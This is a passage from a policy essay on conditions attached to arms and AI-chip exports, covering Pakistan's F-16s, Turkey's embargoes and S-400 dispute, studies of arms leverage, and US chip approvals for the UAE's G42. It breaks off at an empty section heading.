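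Congress also required around-the-clock monitoring. American teams at two air bases, Shahbaz and Mushaf, watch the advanced F-16s and their AMRAAMs, guided missiles for shooting down other aircraft. In July 2019 the Defense Department proposed to continue this work with 60 contractors at an estimated cost of $125 million, according to the Congressional Record's *Arms Sales Notification* (2019). The teams observe and report, but may not train Pakistani personnel or maintain the jets. Their monitoring is far more intensive than the quarterly checks that Golden Sentry requires for ordinary equipment.

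### The air battle over Kashmir

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber from a Pakistan-based group killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. India bombed what it called a training camp inside Pakistan on 26 February. Pakistan retaliated the next day, shooting down an Indian MiG-21 and capturing its pilot.

India said that Pakistan had used F-16s in the attack and displayed pieces of an AMRAAM as proof. Pakistan said it had used JF-17s, a fighter it developed with China, according to Scroll.in. If the pieces came from the battle, they are good evidence that Pakistan used F-16s, because the F-16 is the aircraft in its air force that carries the AMRAAM.

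India also said that one of its jets had shot down an F-16. Counting Pakistan's F-16s is a good way to check this claim. The Week (2019) reported that two senior American defence officials had cast doubt on it in *Foreign Policy*, saying that a US count had found none missing.

Even if Pakistan did use F-16s, it is hard to say whether it broke a promise. India claimed that the terms of sale barred offensive operations. The United States has not published the full terms, and the State Department declined to discuss them, according to The Quint. American officials had often justified the sale as a way to fight terrorists. But according to Camp, they had also told Congress that it would help stabilise the conventional military balance in South Asia. The jets could do that only if Pakistan could use them against India. The United States had also supplied AMRAAM air-to-air missiles, which were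 no use against the Taliban because the Taliban had no air force.

In August 2019 Andrea Thompson, an under secretary of state, wrote to the head of Pakistan's air force that Pakistan had moved F-16s and American missiles to forward bases the United States had not approved, which was inconsistent with the contract. *U.S. News* obtained the letter and published parts of it. Thompson warned that such moves could expose American technology to third parties, according to DT Next's *US reprimanded Pakistan for misusing F-16s*. She also raised concerns about American access and said US officials had not assessed security at the bases for four years.

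The letter did not mention the air battle, though a person who had seen it told *U.S. News* that it was a response to concerns about the use of F-16s over Kashmir. If so, the State Department avoided the question of whether Pakistan had acted in self-defence and complained instead that jets were at unapproved bases, which was easier to establish. In the published passages, the department warned that outsiders might gain access but did not allege that anyone had.

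Staff on site can notice when a jet leaves, but they can't stop Pakistan from flying it to another base in a crisis. Their presence also didn't prevent the four-year gap in security assessments that Thompson described.

### Support for the fleet after the complaint

The United States has continued to support Pakistan's F-16s. In September 2022 it proposed a $450 million package of maintenance and support with no new capabilities, weapons or munitions, according to Kadidal's *US proposes sale to sustain Pakistan F-16s*. In February 2025 the Trump administration exempted $397 million for a programme in Pakistan from a freeze on foreign aid. A congressional aide told Reuters (2025) that the programme monitors the F-16s to ensure Pakistan uses them against terrorists and not India. The 2019 notification describes a narrower role for the American teams, which is to protect technology.

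A larger package, worth $686 million, followed in December 2025. It cleared the congressional review period without objections, according to Dawn's *Washington okays upgrade package for Pakistan's F-16 fleet* (2025). Pakistan has 72 F-16s, and the upgrade would give them Link-16, a system that lets pilots receive information from command centres and other units, according to Janes. The sale was still a proposal in September 2026, when the United States published further details, according to IANS's *US details $686mn Pakistan F-16 upgrade* (2026). The upgrade would keep the jets flying until 2040.

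This support gives the United States some influence, because Pakistan needs American parts and upgrades to keep the fleet useful. It also suggests that the 2019 complaint had little consequence for Pakistan. The United States may have imposed a penalty in private, but its public decisions since then have extended the fleet's life and would now add to its capabilities.

### The Harpoon allegation

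An earlier dispute involved Harpoon anti-ship missiles, 165 of which the United States had supplied to Pakistan. On 23 April 2009, American intelligence agencies detected an unannounced Pakistani missile test. Officials suspected that Pakistan had modified Harpoons to hit targets on land, which would have given its navy a new way to attack India. They protested privately to Pakistan's prime minister in June. The *New York Times* revealed the protest in August, in an article reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Accuses Pakistan of Altering Missiles* (2015). The officials also accused Pakistan of modifying American P-3C patrol aircraft to attack targets on land.

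Time reported that Pakistan "categorically rejected" the missile charge and said it had made the new missile itself. Robert Hewson, who edited a reference work on air-launched weapons, said the Harpoon lacked the range for a land-attack missile, and that Pakistan had little need to rework old American missiles because it already had more modern ones of its own and from China.

Pakistan made the unusual offer to let American officials inspect its Harpoons. A State Department spokesman confirmed an agreement in principle on inspections, according to NDTV's *Have taken Pak missile alteration seriously*. Neither government appears to have published results, so the allegation remains unproven.

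An inspection could have settled part of the dispute. If officials had found all of Pakistan's unfired Harpoons with their original parts, they would have known that Pakistan could not have converted many of them. But they still would not have known whether its engineers had studied one and used what they learned in a new design, because doing so can leave the missile intact. This makes learning from a weapon much harder to police than altering it, and the same would be true of a company that learned to make better chips by studying imported ones.

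The accusation had little visible effect on American support. Congress was considering $7.5 billion in civilian aid to Pakistan over five years, and the *Times* wrote that the dispute might delay or even block the aid. President Obama signed the aid bill that October. The first new F-16s were ready for delivery the following summer.

### Limits built into the hardware

The exporter can avoid some of these disputes by selling a weapon that can't do what the exporter forbids. Hillen told the House committee that Pakistan's new F-16s would not be able to carry nuclear weapons. They would also lack technologies that help an F-16 penetrate another country's heavily defended airspace. Congressman Dana Rohrabacher asked whether someone could alter the jets to carry a nuclear weapon. Hillen conceded this was "certainly possible", but said American monitoring and influence would help prevent it.

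His answer suggests that it matters how the exporter builds in a limit. If the exporter leaves a part out, the buyer has to make it or find another supplier, and then get it to work with the rest of the aircraft. If the exporter only disables the part, the buyer may just have to work out how to turn it back on. A country with good engineers could do either, but replacing a missing part will usually take longer. Leaving the part out also does more to prevent the buyer from learning how it works.

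The United States built a limit into HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher that it began sending to Ukraine in June 2022. A standard HIMARS can fire guided rockets with a range of about 80 km or a larger missile called ATACMS, some versions of which can fly about 300 km. Ukraine had promised not to use the launchers against targets on Russian territory. In December 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States had also secretly altered the 20 launchers it had supplied so that they could not fire ATACMS. American officials wanted to reduce the risk of a wider war with Russia.

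At that point the United States had not given Ukraine any ATACMS, but the altered launchers could not have fired one even if Ukraine had obtained it from another country that owned the missile. Unlike a promise by the Ukrainian government, the limit would also have applied to anyone who captured a launcher.

The alteration works without an inspector to detect a breach or an official willing to punish one. With HIMARS, the United States made the difficult decision before delivery, whereas in Yemen and Gaza it had to decide what to do about an important partner after people had died. Deciding beforehand is an advantage because the exporter has rarely imposed a serious penalty afterwards. This advantage partly explains the interest in built-in functions for AI chips.

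However, the alteration limited the range of Ukraine's strikes, not their purpose. Ukraine could still have fired the shorter-range rockets at Russian towns near the border, which its promise forbade, but it could not have fired ATACMS at a Russian ammunition depot deep inside occupied Ukraine, even though its promise allowed that. The promise was still necessary because a launcher cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

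The exporter can also change its mind. The United States supplied ATACMS in 2023, and Ukraine first fired them that October. Ukraine had other launchers that could fire the missile, so this alone doesn't show what happened to the altered launchers. But as with South Korea's ceiling, the United States withheld the longer range only as long as it thought doing so was worth the disadvantage to its partner.

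## Threats to cut off supply, from Turkey to the statistical studies

The conditions described so far depend largely on the threat that a buyer who breaks its promises may lose future supplies. The United States has seldom carried out this threat against an important partner. Turkey, a NATO member since 1952, is the main exception. Since 1975 the United States and its allies have at various times denied it spare parts, armed drones, drone components and stealth fighters, so its history shows how a buyer responds when suppliers carry out the threat.

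### The embargo over Cyprus

In July 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup there installed a more pro-Greek government. It used American equipment to occupy the northern third of the island, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)-U.S. Relations*. Turkey's aid agreement required US approval before it used American weapons, so this was a much clearer case of misuse than most. In December the Senate voted to end arms sales and military aid unless President Ford reached a diplomatic solution by the 10th, according to the Byrd Center's *The Turkish Arms Embargo Part I*. He failed, and the embargo began on 5 February 1975.

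Turkey had bought or received almost all its military equipment from the United States. *The U.S. Arms Embargo of 1975–1978* (Durmaz 2014), a master's thesis by a Turkish army officer, reports that within a couple of months of the embargo, half of Turkey's military aircraft were out of use for lack of spare parts. Turkey bought ten F-104S fighters from Italy, and West Germany agreed to hand over surplus fighters and tanks and resumed a $100 million aid programme. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had encouraged the Germans because he wanted to keep NATO's southern flank strong. The administration was therefore helping to relieve the pressure that Congress was trying to put on Turkey.

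Turkey also put pressure on the United States. According to Cebeci's *Middle Power Agency* (2026), Turkey took over 21 American installations, which housed 5,000 personnel, but left NATO's own functions alone. It also accepted about $650 million in Soviet economic aid. A *Washington Post* article in the Ford Library reports that in July 1975 Ford offered $50 million of military aid if Turkey would restore American rights to the bases. Turkey refused and insisted on the full right to buy arms. The United States partly lifted the embargo that October and ended it in 1978.

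The embargo failed in its main aim, since Turkish troops are still in northern Cyprus, but it made the occupation more expensive. Turkey's defence spending reached nearly 30 percent of its budget in 1977–78, though Turkey would have spent some of that on the Cyprus campaign anyway.

The embargo's most lasting effect was probably on Turkish industry. Turkey had built aircraft between the world wars, but stopped after American military aid made home production look expensive. It founded the electronics company Aselsan in 1975 and later required foreign arms companies to manufacture in Turkey part of what they sold there. Over the following decades, the imported share of its defence equipment fell from 70 percent to 30 percent, according to the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023). Durmaz gives the embargo much of the credit, which is plausible, although a growing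 economy would have made a larger arms industry affordable anyway.

### Drones and their parts

Turkey later asked to buy armed American drones to use against the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. In 2010 US officials warned that Turkey's positions on Israel and Iran would make its requests for weapons harder to get through Congress. Turkey did not change those positions enough to satisfy Congress, and it never got the drones.

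The Turkish company Baykar developed an armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, which fired its first missiles in tests in 2015. It carries about a tenth of the load of an American Reaper, but it was good enough for Turkey's campaigns against the PKK and in Syria, and Turkey has since exported it to many countries. The refusal delayed Turkey by a few years and left it with less capable drones, and the United States lost any say in how Turkey used its drones or who else got them.

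At first the TB2 relied on a camera made in Canada. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the camera because Azerbaijan was using TB2s against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. It cancelled the permits in April 2021 after concluding that this use was inconsistent with Turkey's end-use assurances. This is one of the few cases in which an exporter promptly investigated a suspected breach and then penalized an ally. Baykar switched to a camera from Aselsan, the company Turkey had founded during the 1975 embargo. Canada eased its restrictions in January 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO, a step unrelated to Turkey's use of the cameras.

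### The S-400 and the F-35

Turkey had much more to lose when it decided to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system. It had joined the programme to develop the F-35 stealth fighter in 2002 and planned to buy as many as 100 of the jets. Its companies made more than 900 of the jet's components and did an estimated 6 to 7 percent of the programme's industrial work, according to *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026).

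The United States told Turkey not to take delivery of the Russian S-400. It feared that if Turkey operated both the S-400 and the F-35, the S-400's radar could collect information on how to detect the jet. It offered to sell Turkey the American Patriot system, but the two governments could not agree on terms. The first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019, and within days the United States announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme. Turkey had accepted its first F-35 at a ceremony in Texas a year earlier, but its jets were still in the United States, so the US government could keep them.

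Turkey lost its planned F-35 fleet and billions of dollars in expected work. The United States had to find new suppliers for the parts Turkey made, and Turkish production contracts had largely ended by 2022. Congress passed a law that bars F-35 transfers while Turkey has the S-400. In December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions that stopped American export licences for Turkey's defence procurement agency.

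Turkey kept the S-400s, but the Stimson Center reported in 2023 that it had refrained from activating them for fear of further sanctions and of losing Western aircraft. Turkey also threatened to buy Russian fighters, which many observers thought was a bargaining tactic, but it turned mostly to the West instead. In 2024 it obtained US approval for 40 new F-16s and 79 upgrade kits, again just after it had approved Sweden's NATO membership, and it later agreed to buy 20 Eurofighters. Turkey is also developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, but the prototypes use American engines. Turkish industry had replaced an American drone within a few years, but it still had no replacement for the F-35 seven years after Turkey lost it.

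The dispute may now be close to a settlement. In July 2026 Trump said he would lift the sanctions (Pamuk and Hayatsever 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he said Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the S-400s so that it could legally buy F-35s (Holland and Pamuk 2026, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*). But the State Department told Newdick that its position had not changed, and the US defence secretary said the United States would have to verify the transfer first. Neither government has announced who will take the systems. On 3 December Turkish officials were still negotiating over sanctions and the F-35 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Defense officials*).

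If Turkey gives up the S-400s, the United States will have got most of what it wanted, but about seven years late. The threat of losing the F-35 did not stop Turkey from buying the missiles. The prospect of getting the jet back seems to have had more effect, helped by a demand that was narrow and easy to check. The Emirati company G42 had already accepted a similar bargain when it removed Chinese equipment to get American AI chips. Congress also left the president little room to give way, because officials must certify to it that Turkey has met the law's terms before any F-35 transfer.

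### Studies of American leverage

We can't learn from one country's history how often such threats work. Several researchers have therefore looked for patterns across many countries, but these patterns are hard to interpret because suppliers choose whom to arm and whom to threaten. If the United States gives the most military aid to strategically important governments that are hard to work with, aid will appear to make governments less cooperative even if it has no effect.

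Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, studied 191 American attempts to influence other countries through arms supplies between 1950 and 1992. He classed each attempt as a success or a failure and tested 16 factors that might explain the result. Success was more likely when the United States:

- used promises or rewards
- supplied more of the recipient's arms
- dealt with a civilian government
- tried to change foreign policy
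- acted in the first half of the Cold War, when it was generally more powerful

The finding on rewards fits the F-35 case, but officials may have saved threats for the most stubborn governments. Threats would then have a worse record than rewards even if they were just as effective. The data also make leverage look weaker than it is because they leave out buyers that behaved well to avoid an expected penalty, which the United States never had to try to influence.

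A later study, Sullivan, Tessman and Li's *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), used records of events between governments to measure general cooperation with the United States from 1990 to 2004. It found that, with limited exceptions, more military aid led to less cooperation. Countries that received aid were also less cooperative than countries that received none, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, a summary of the research.

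The study also found that the United States did not punish defiance. When a recipient became less cooperative, its aid often rose, and more cooperative recipients tended to get less aid later. The researchers think the best explanation is "reverse leverage", in which the United States depends on a recipient for bases, intelligence or oil and may have more trouble replacing the recipient than the recipient would have replacing American aid. Turkey used its bases as leverage of this kind in 1975.

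Sullivan and colleagues tried to address the selection problem by controlling for how similar each country's preferences were to those of the United States, and by modeling both which countries get aid and what the aid does. Such models help only if they capture the main reasons countries get aid, and some of those reasons, such as a secret intelligence arrangement, are hard to measure. The study also covers aid rather than purchases, and it measures general cooperation, which is different from compliance with particular conditions. A government could oppose American foreign policy and still guard its missiles properly. I therefore put more weight on the finding that the United States failed to punish defiance than on the claim that aid reduced cooperation.

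Archival research offers some evidence that small partners have leverage too. *Arms for influence?* (Spindel, 2023) examined US arms sales during the Cold War and found that Taiwan got more weapons by complaining of mistreatment. American officials worried that other allies would doubt their reliability. Pakistan tried the same approach and failed. Spindel argues that these complaints work best for partners with a good record of cooperation, though two main cases are too few to establish a general rule.

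### Studies of UN arms embargoes

A UN embargo should be a stronger threat than an American one, because every member state has to obey it. *United Nations Arms Embargoes* (2007), by Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman with two colleagues at Uppsala University, covers all 27 mandatory UN embargoes in force at some point between 1990 and 2006. The targets' conduct improved in only a quarter of the study's 100 yearly observations. The measures of conduct depended on the embargo's purpose, and included violence against civilians, battle-related violence and progress on peace agreements.

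Even these improvements may have had other causes. Several followed the death, arrest or departure of a leader, such as Charles Taylor's resignation as president of Liberia in 2003, and UN peacekeepers were present in 17 of the 27 cases. But the low success rate does not show that embargoes have no effect, since conduct might have been worse without them. The UN also imposes embargoes on some of the world's worst conflicts, where conduct would be hard to change by any means, and eight of the embargoes had been in place for less than about three years.

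The researchers also identified 21 occasions when the Security Council or one of its five permanent members publicly threatened an embargo. They counted a threat as credible only if no permanent member publicly opposed the embargo or supplied the target with arms after the threat. Only five threats passed this test. A government is unlikely to fear a cut-off when one of the countries threatening it is still delivering weapons. In two of the 21 cases, the target improved its conduct and avoided an embargo.

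Embargoes are somewhat better at reducing the supply of arms. Klomp (2025) combined more than 150 estimates from earlier research in *Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?* and found a weak average effect. But mandatory, comprehensive embargoes by several suppliers cut transfers of major weapons substantially, especially in the first year. For small arms, Baronchelli (2021) found in *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons* that embargoes reduced the targets' imports by 33 percent between 1990 and 2017. Trade data omit most smuggling, so the true reduction may be smaller.

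Some of the missing weapons may be arriving through neighbouring countries. *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Böhmelt, 2021) uses data on 164 countries from 1960 to 2018 to compare the neighbours of countries at war under an embargo with the neighbours of countries at war without one. An embargo was associated with an increase of roughly 73 percent in the neighbours' imports of major weapons (a rise of 0.546 in the natural logarithm).

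The study does not prove that the neighbours passed the extra weapons on. They may have been arming themselves against a dangerous country next door, or exporters may have been looking for new customers. Bove and Böhmelt found no increase in wars between states after an embargo, which weakens the first explanation a little, but a government can buy weapons out of fear without going to war. They suggest using unusual increases to decide where to investigate.

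Cutting off arms can also make a government's conduct worse. Jadoon and Early (2024), in *Embargoes, weapons, and violence*, studied embargoes between 1989 and 2004 and found evidence that embargoes that weaken a government may lead it to use violence against civilians to control threats at home. The effect was smaller when the government could still get arms from other suppliers. It is hard to know how much of the violence the embargoes caused, because governments that attack civilians are more likely to face an embargo.

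### Whether a refused buyer goes to a rival

Officials often defend a controversial sale by saying that if the United States refuses, someone else will sell the buyer the same thing. Armed drones are the best evidence for this argument. For years the United States sold them to very few countries, partly because the Missile Technology Control Regime discourages exports of large drones as well as missiles. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Jordan, all of which had failed to get the American drones they wanted.

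The United States offered the UAE only an unarmed version of its Predator, so the UAE bought Chinese Wing Loongs, which UN experts later reported seeing in the Libyan war. The American refusal did not keep armed drones out of that war, and it left the United States with no conditions to enforce. In 2020 the Trump administration loosened its interpretation of the regime's rules for drones, in part because American companies were losing sales to China.

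But the Chinese drones were worse than the American ones. Iraq also bought Chinese CH-4s, and in 2019 a Pentagon inspector general reported that only one of its more than ten was fully working. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale the same year. The UAE still wanted American drones and agreed in January 2021 to buy 18 of them, but the deal later stalled. Some of these countries might also have bought Chinese drones without an American refusal, because they were cheaper. The drones show that a clearly worse substitute can still let a buyer do what the exporter wanted to prevent, which is a reason to take Chinese AI chips seriously.

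Changing suppliers is much harder for more complex weapons. A Lockheed Martin executive quoted by Spindel said, "When you buy an airplane, you also buy a supplier and a supply line." A new fighter needs new spare parts, maintenance and training, and has to work with the buyer's other equipment. Many modern weapons also need software updates from the manufacturer. A buyer that quarrels with its old supplier may lose support for the aircraft it already has while it waits for new ones. The Stimson Center argues that these difficulties make it too simple to say that "someone else will" supply the weapons.

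Pakistan has bought more than 40 percent of its imported arms from China since the 1960s, and it bought more when the United States suspended supplies. But most of the Chinese weapons were less advanced during the Cold War, and Pakistan has made concessions to keep American support for its F-16s. When Turkey couldn't buy from the United States, it bought mainly from other NATO countries, which often coordinate their policies. Several of them suspended sales after Turkey attacked Kurdish forces in Syria in 2019.

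Buyers that depend on a supplier don't always obey it, though. The Stimson Center couldn't identify much influence that the United States had gained from arming Turkey, which continued to act against American interests in Syria and to deepen its relations with Russia. A dependent buyer has a reason to avoid a complete break, so it may accept a limited demand, such as leaving an air defence system switched off. It is much less likely to give up something it considers vital, and a broad cut-off gives it a reason to find another supplier or start making the weapon itself.

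## AI chips for the United Arab Emirates

The UAE bought Chinese drones when the United States would not sell it armed ones, and it apparently passed weapons to armed groups despite promises to its suppliers. The United States had more leverage with AI chips because no Chinese supplier could match Nvidia's. Between 2023 and 2026, the UAE's leading AI company, G42, gave up Chinese equipment, began adopting Microsoft's policies on responsible AI and agreed to build a system that would let American officials monitor its data centres. By July 2026, G42 could buy AI chips without a licence. Most of what the United States publicly asked for concerned Chinese access to the chips. The only published duties to make AI safer came from G42's partnership with Microsoft.

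### How G42 came to remove its Chinese equipment

G42 was founded in 2018. According to Fortune (2023), its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. He is also the president's brother, so a promise from G42 is close to a promise from the state.

In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls to many countries besides China, including the UAE, which was on an American list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Exporters then needed a licence to send advanced AI chips there. The Biden administration had already flagged G42's links to Chinese companies such as Huawei as a security risk, and those links now became a serious problem for G42. In December 2023 G42 sided publicly with the United States, as Confino (2023) reported in *‘We cannot work with both sides’*.

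G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in various Chinese technology companies. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a report for CSET, calls these decisions voluntary because they went beyond what G42's agreement with Microsoft required. They were voluntary only in a narrow sense, since G42 could not get the chips without American approval. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, the Biden administration reasoned that foreign governments would put up with a lot of procedure to get superior American technology.

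The timing helped the United States because G42 acted while it was still waiting for the chips. The security plan for Pakistan's F-16s had likewise required Pakistan to act before it received the jets.

It is harder to tell how complete the break was. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Some of the checking may have been secret. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a former CIA officer investigated G42's links with China and later helped Abu Dhabi meet American security demands. But G42's reported ties to Huawei may still have worried the State Department after the break, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

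### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, this is a contract between Microsoft and G42, which they wrote in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. They have not released the text. Their announcements and press reports describe three kinds of terms:

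- Security: the companies must comply with US export law, raise their security standards and guard against diversion. Microsoft has considered a "vault within a vault", which would separate the advanced chips and model weights from the rest of a G42 data centre.
- Customers: G42 would use know-your-customer checks to exclude Chinese entities.
- Responsible AI: G42 would adopt Microsoft's policies on designing and using AI applications. These include digital safety and cybersecurity plans for training and deploying models, and "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

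The responsible-AI terms are the closest existing example of a safety obligation tied to AI compute. They cover G42's own AI, and complying with them should produce records that an inspector could request, such as the safety plan for a particular model.

However, the companies have published little about these terms. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) presents red teaming as a way to harden AI systems against attack, which protects the model at least as much as it protects the public. The announcement does not specify a standard that a model has to meet, what happens to a model that fails, or which accidents G42 has to report. It also describes G42 as "now adopting" the policies five months after the deal. The adoption was connected to commitments the companies had made to both governments, but without the text we can't tell whether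 the policies are enforceable terms of the contract or something less binding.

Microsoft is best placed to enforce its agreement with G42. A joint compliance committee meets every quarter, and teams from the two companies review progress weekly. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts. Most promises about weapons have no such remedy. A contract can set financial penalties for smaller breaches, and an arbitrator has fewer diplomatic reasons to overlook them than a government does.

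But Microsoft has reason to avoid a dispute with G42, because it owns part of the company and sells it cloud services. Commerce Department staff faced a similar conflict when they had to both promote American gun sales and inspect the buyers. Microsoft says that the US and UAE governments oversee the companies' work under the agreement. But the US government is not a party to the contract, so it would have to enforce the terms mainly through its control over chip licences.

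In September 2024, the US government approved a shipment of advanced chips to a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE. According to Chavez, the approval restricted access and use to reduce the risk of diversion. If the licence addressed only diversion, G42 could have broken its promise to Microsoft by failing to red-team a model without breaching the licence.

The agreement also appears to cover only the cloud systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres, leaving out G42 projects that run on other technology. That omission mattered less while Microsoft controlled the advanced chips, but it became a large gap once G42 could buy its own.

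### The 2025 framework and the first large approvals

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, shortly after his administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for limiting chip exports worldwide. The two governments agreed on a framework for cooperation, and G42 announced a 10-square-mile campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The UAE would match its spending on data centres at home with investments in American ones.

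Under a preliminary agreement, the United States would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff and to require activity logs, audits and a US right of inspection. In October 2025 the two governments were still negotiating the details. Stargate UAE, the first project on the campus, had no equivalent of the Microsoft agreement and therefore no published terms on responsible AI.

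G42 was reportedly not among the first companies to get approval. A spokesperson responded by citing its "gold-standard" security, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

On 19 November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It gave the same allowance to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or about 2 percent of the planned Abu Dhabi campus.

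Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department has not published. The department said BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so they may not have been final when it announced the approvals. In January 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish them, mainly so that companies would know what to build. Publication would also show whether any cover safety, such as a duty to report accidents with AI models. The department's wording could include such a duty, though the negotiations before the approvals had been mostly about China.

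G42 said that a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment would govern its chips. Inc. Arabia reported that G42 had built the system itself and got it approved under Commerce Department guidelines.

At the February 2026 hearing, Helberg said G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of US export rules. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that he called the system "unprecedented" and said other partner countries might adopt it.

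If the system works as Helberg described, American officials could learn far more about how a buyer uses its chips than Golden Sentry's inspectors learn about weapons. However, G42 is building the system, so officials will need a way to check that the data are complete. Helberg also described the system as monitoring who uses the chips, and officials couldn't tell from a log of approved customers whether those customers' models were safe.

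According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver the investments it had promised, a condition unrelated to security or safety. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would continue to match in the United States what it built in the UAE, UAE Preferred reported. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42.

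### Who needs a licence under the July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement for the most important buyers. It published the change in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which contains many of America's closest allies. Countries in this group can normally receive AI chips without a licence, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only certain buyers. Some of the exempt buyers also qualify for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which allows licence-free exports of some military items, satellites and other sensitive goods.

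| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | STA? | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
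| MGX, a state-backed investment company | No | No | BIS "intends to favorably review" licence applications |
| Other companies | No | No | Can ask BIS to add them to the list |

The rule does not cap the number of chips. A sale can go ahead without a licence only if the company taking delivery and every end user are on the list. BIS did not explain in the rule how this requirement applies to customers who rent computing power over a network. It had previously advised that renting was not an export, so a remote customer might not count as an end user.

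Approval does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which requires licences for certain uses and users whatever the destination's status. An exporter would still need a licence if it knew that the chips were for work on nuclear weapons, for example, or for a company on the US list of restricted foreign entities. But BIS also loosened part 744 for the UAE by lifting restrictions on goods for certain missile and drone systems. The remaining controls in part 744 do not require anyone to test an AI model.

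BIS did not write the November 2025 requirements into the new rule, or make G42's approval depend on its monitoring system. It also did not explain whether the conditions of the earlier licences still apply to chips delivered under them. BIS expects the wider changes to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year. That is not many, but each application gives BIS a chance to impose conditions on a sale.

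The investment pledges aren't in the regulatory text either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. If the UAE fell behind on those investments, it would not automatically lose access to chips. BIS would have to amend the rule, just as a president has to decide to penalise an arms buyer.

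The promise to MGX is a single sentence in the rule's preamble. It attracted attention because MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a cryptocurrency issued by a company affiliated with Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. At the February hearing, Democrats had also pointed out that a firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of the same cryptocurrency company. Helberg denied that this had helped the UAE get chips, and said the United States wants to export them. Nobody has found improper conduct. But if officials have a financial reason to keep a buyer happy, a threat to cut it off becomes less credible.

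### The deadline for G42 to become American

According to the preamble, G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval again if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027". The binding regulatory text also gives 6 April, although *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), by Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, gives 10 April.

The regulatory text also differs from the preamble in substance. It makes the approval expire automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice, and it does not mention becoming an American company. On a literal reading, G42 could sell itself to American investors and still lose its approval if BIS did nothing. BIS could also extend the approval without any sale. The rule does not define "U.S. companies", so BIS has a lot of discretion over what counts as one.

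According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment and has not announced a decision.

The automatic expiry is a stronger enforcement device than most arms agreements contain. When the Biden administration concluded that the UAE was still arming Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, any penalty required someone in Washington to act. Under the chip rule, G42 loses its licence-free access if Washington does nothing. TNW points out that this makes it hard for G42 to plan a multi-gigawatt campus, because it doesn't know whether it will be able to buy chips in a year's time. The penalty also applies only to new purchases, and G42 could build up a large stock before April.

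American ownership would give the US government more oversight of G42, but it wouldn't by itself create a safety obligation, because American owners wouldn't have to test their models unless a law or contract required it.

### Military help and the case for trusting the UAE

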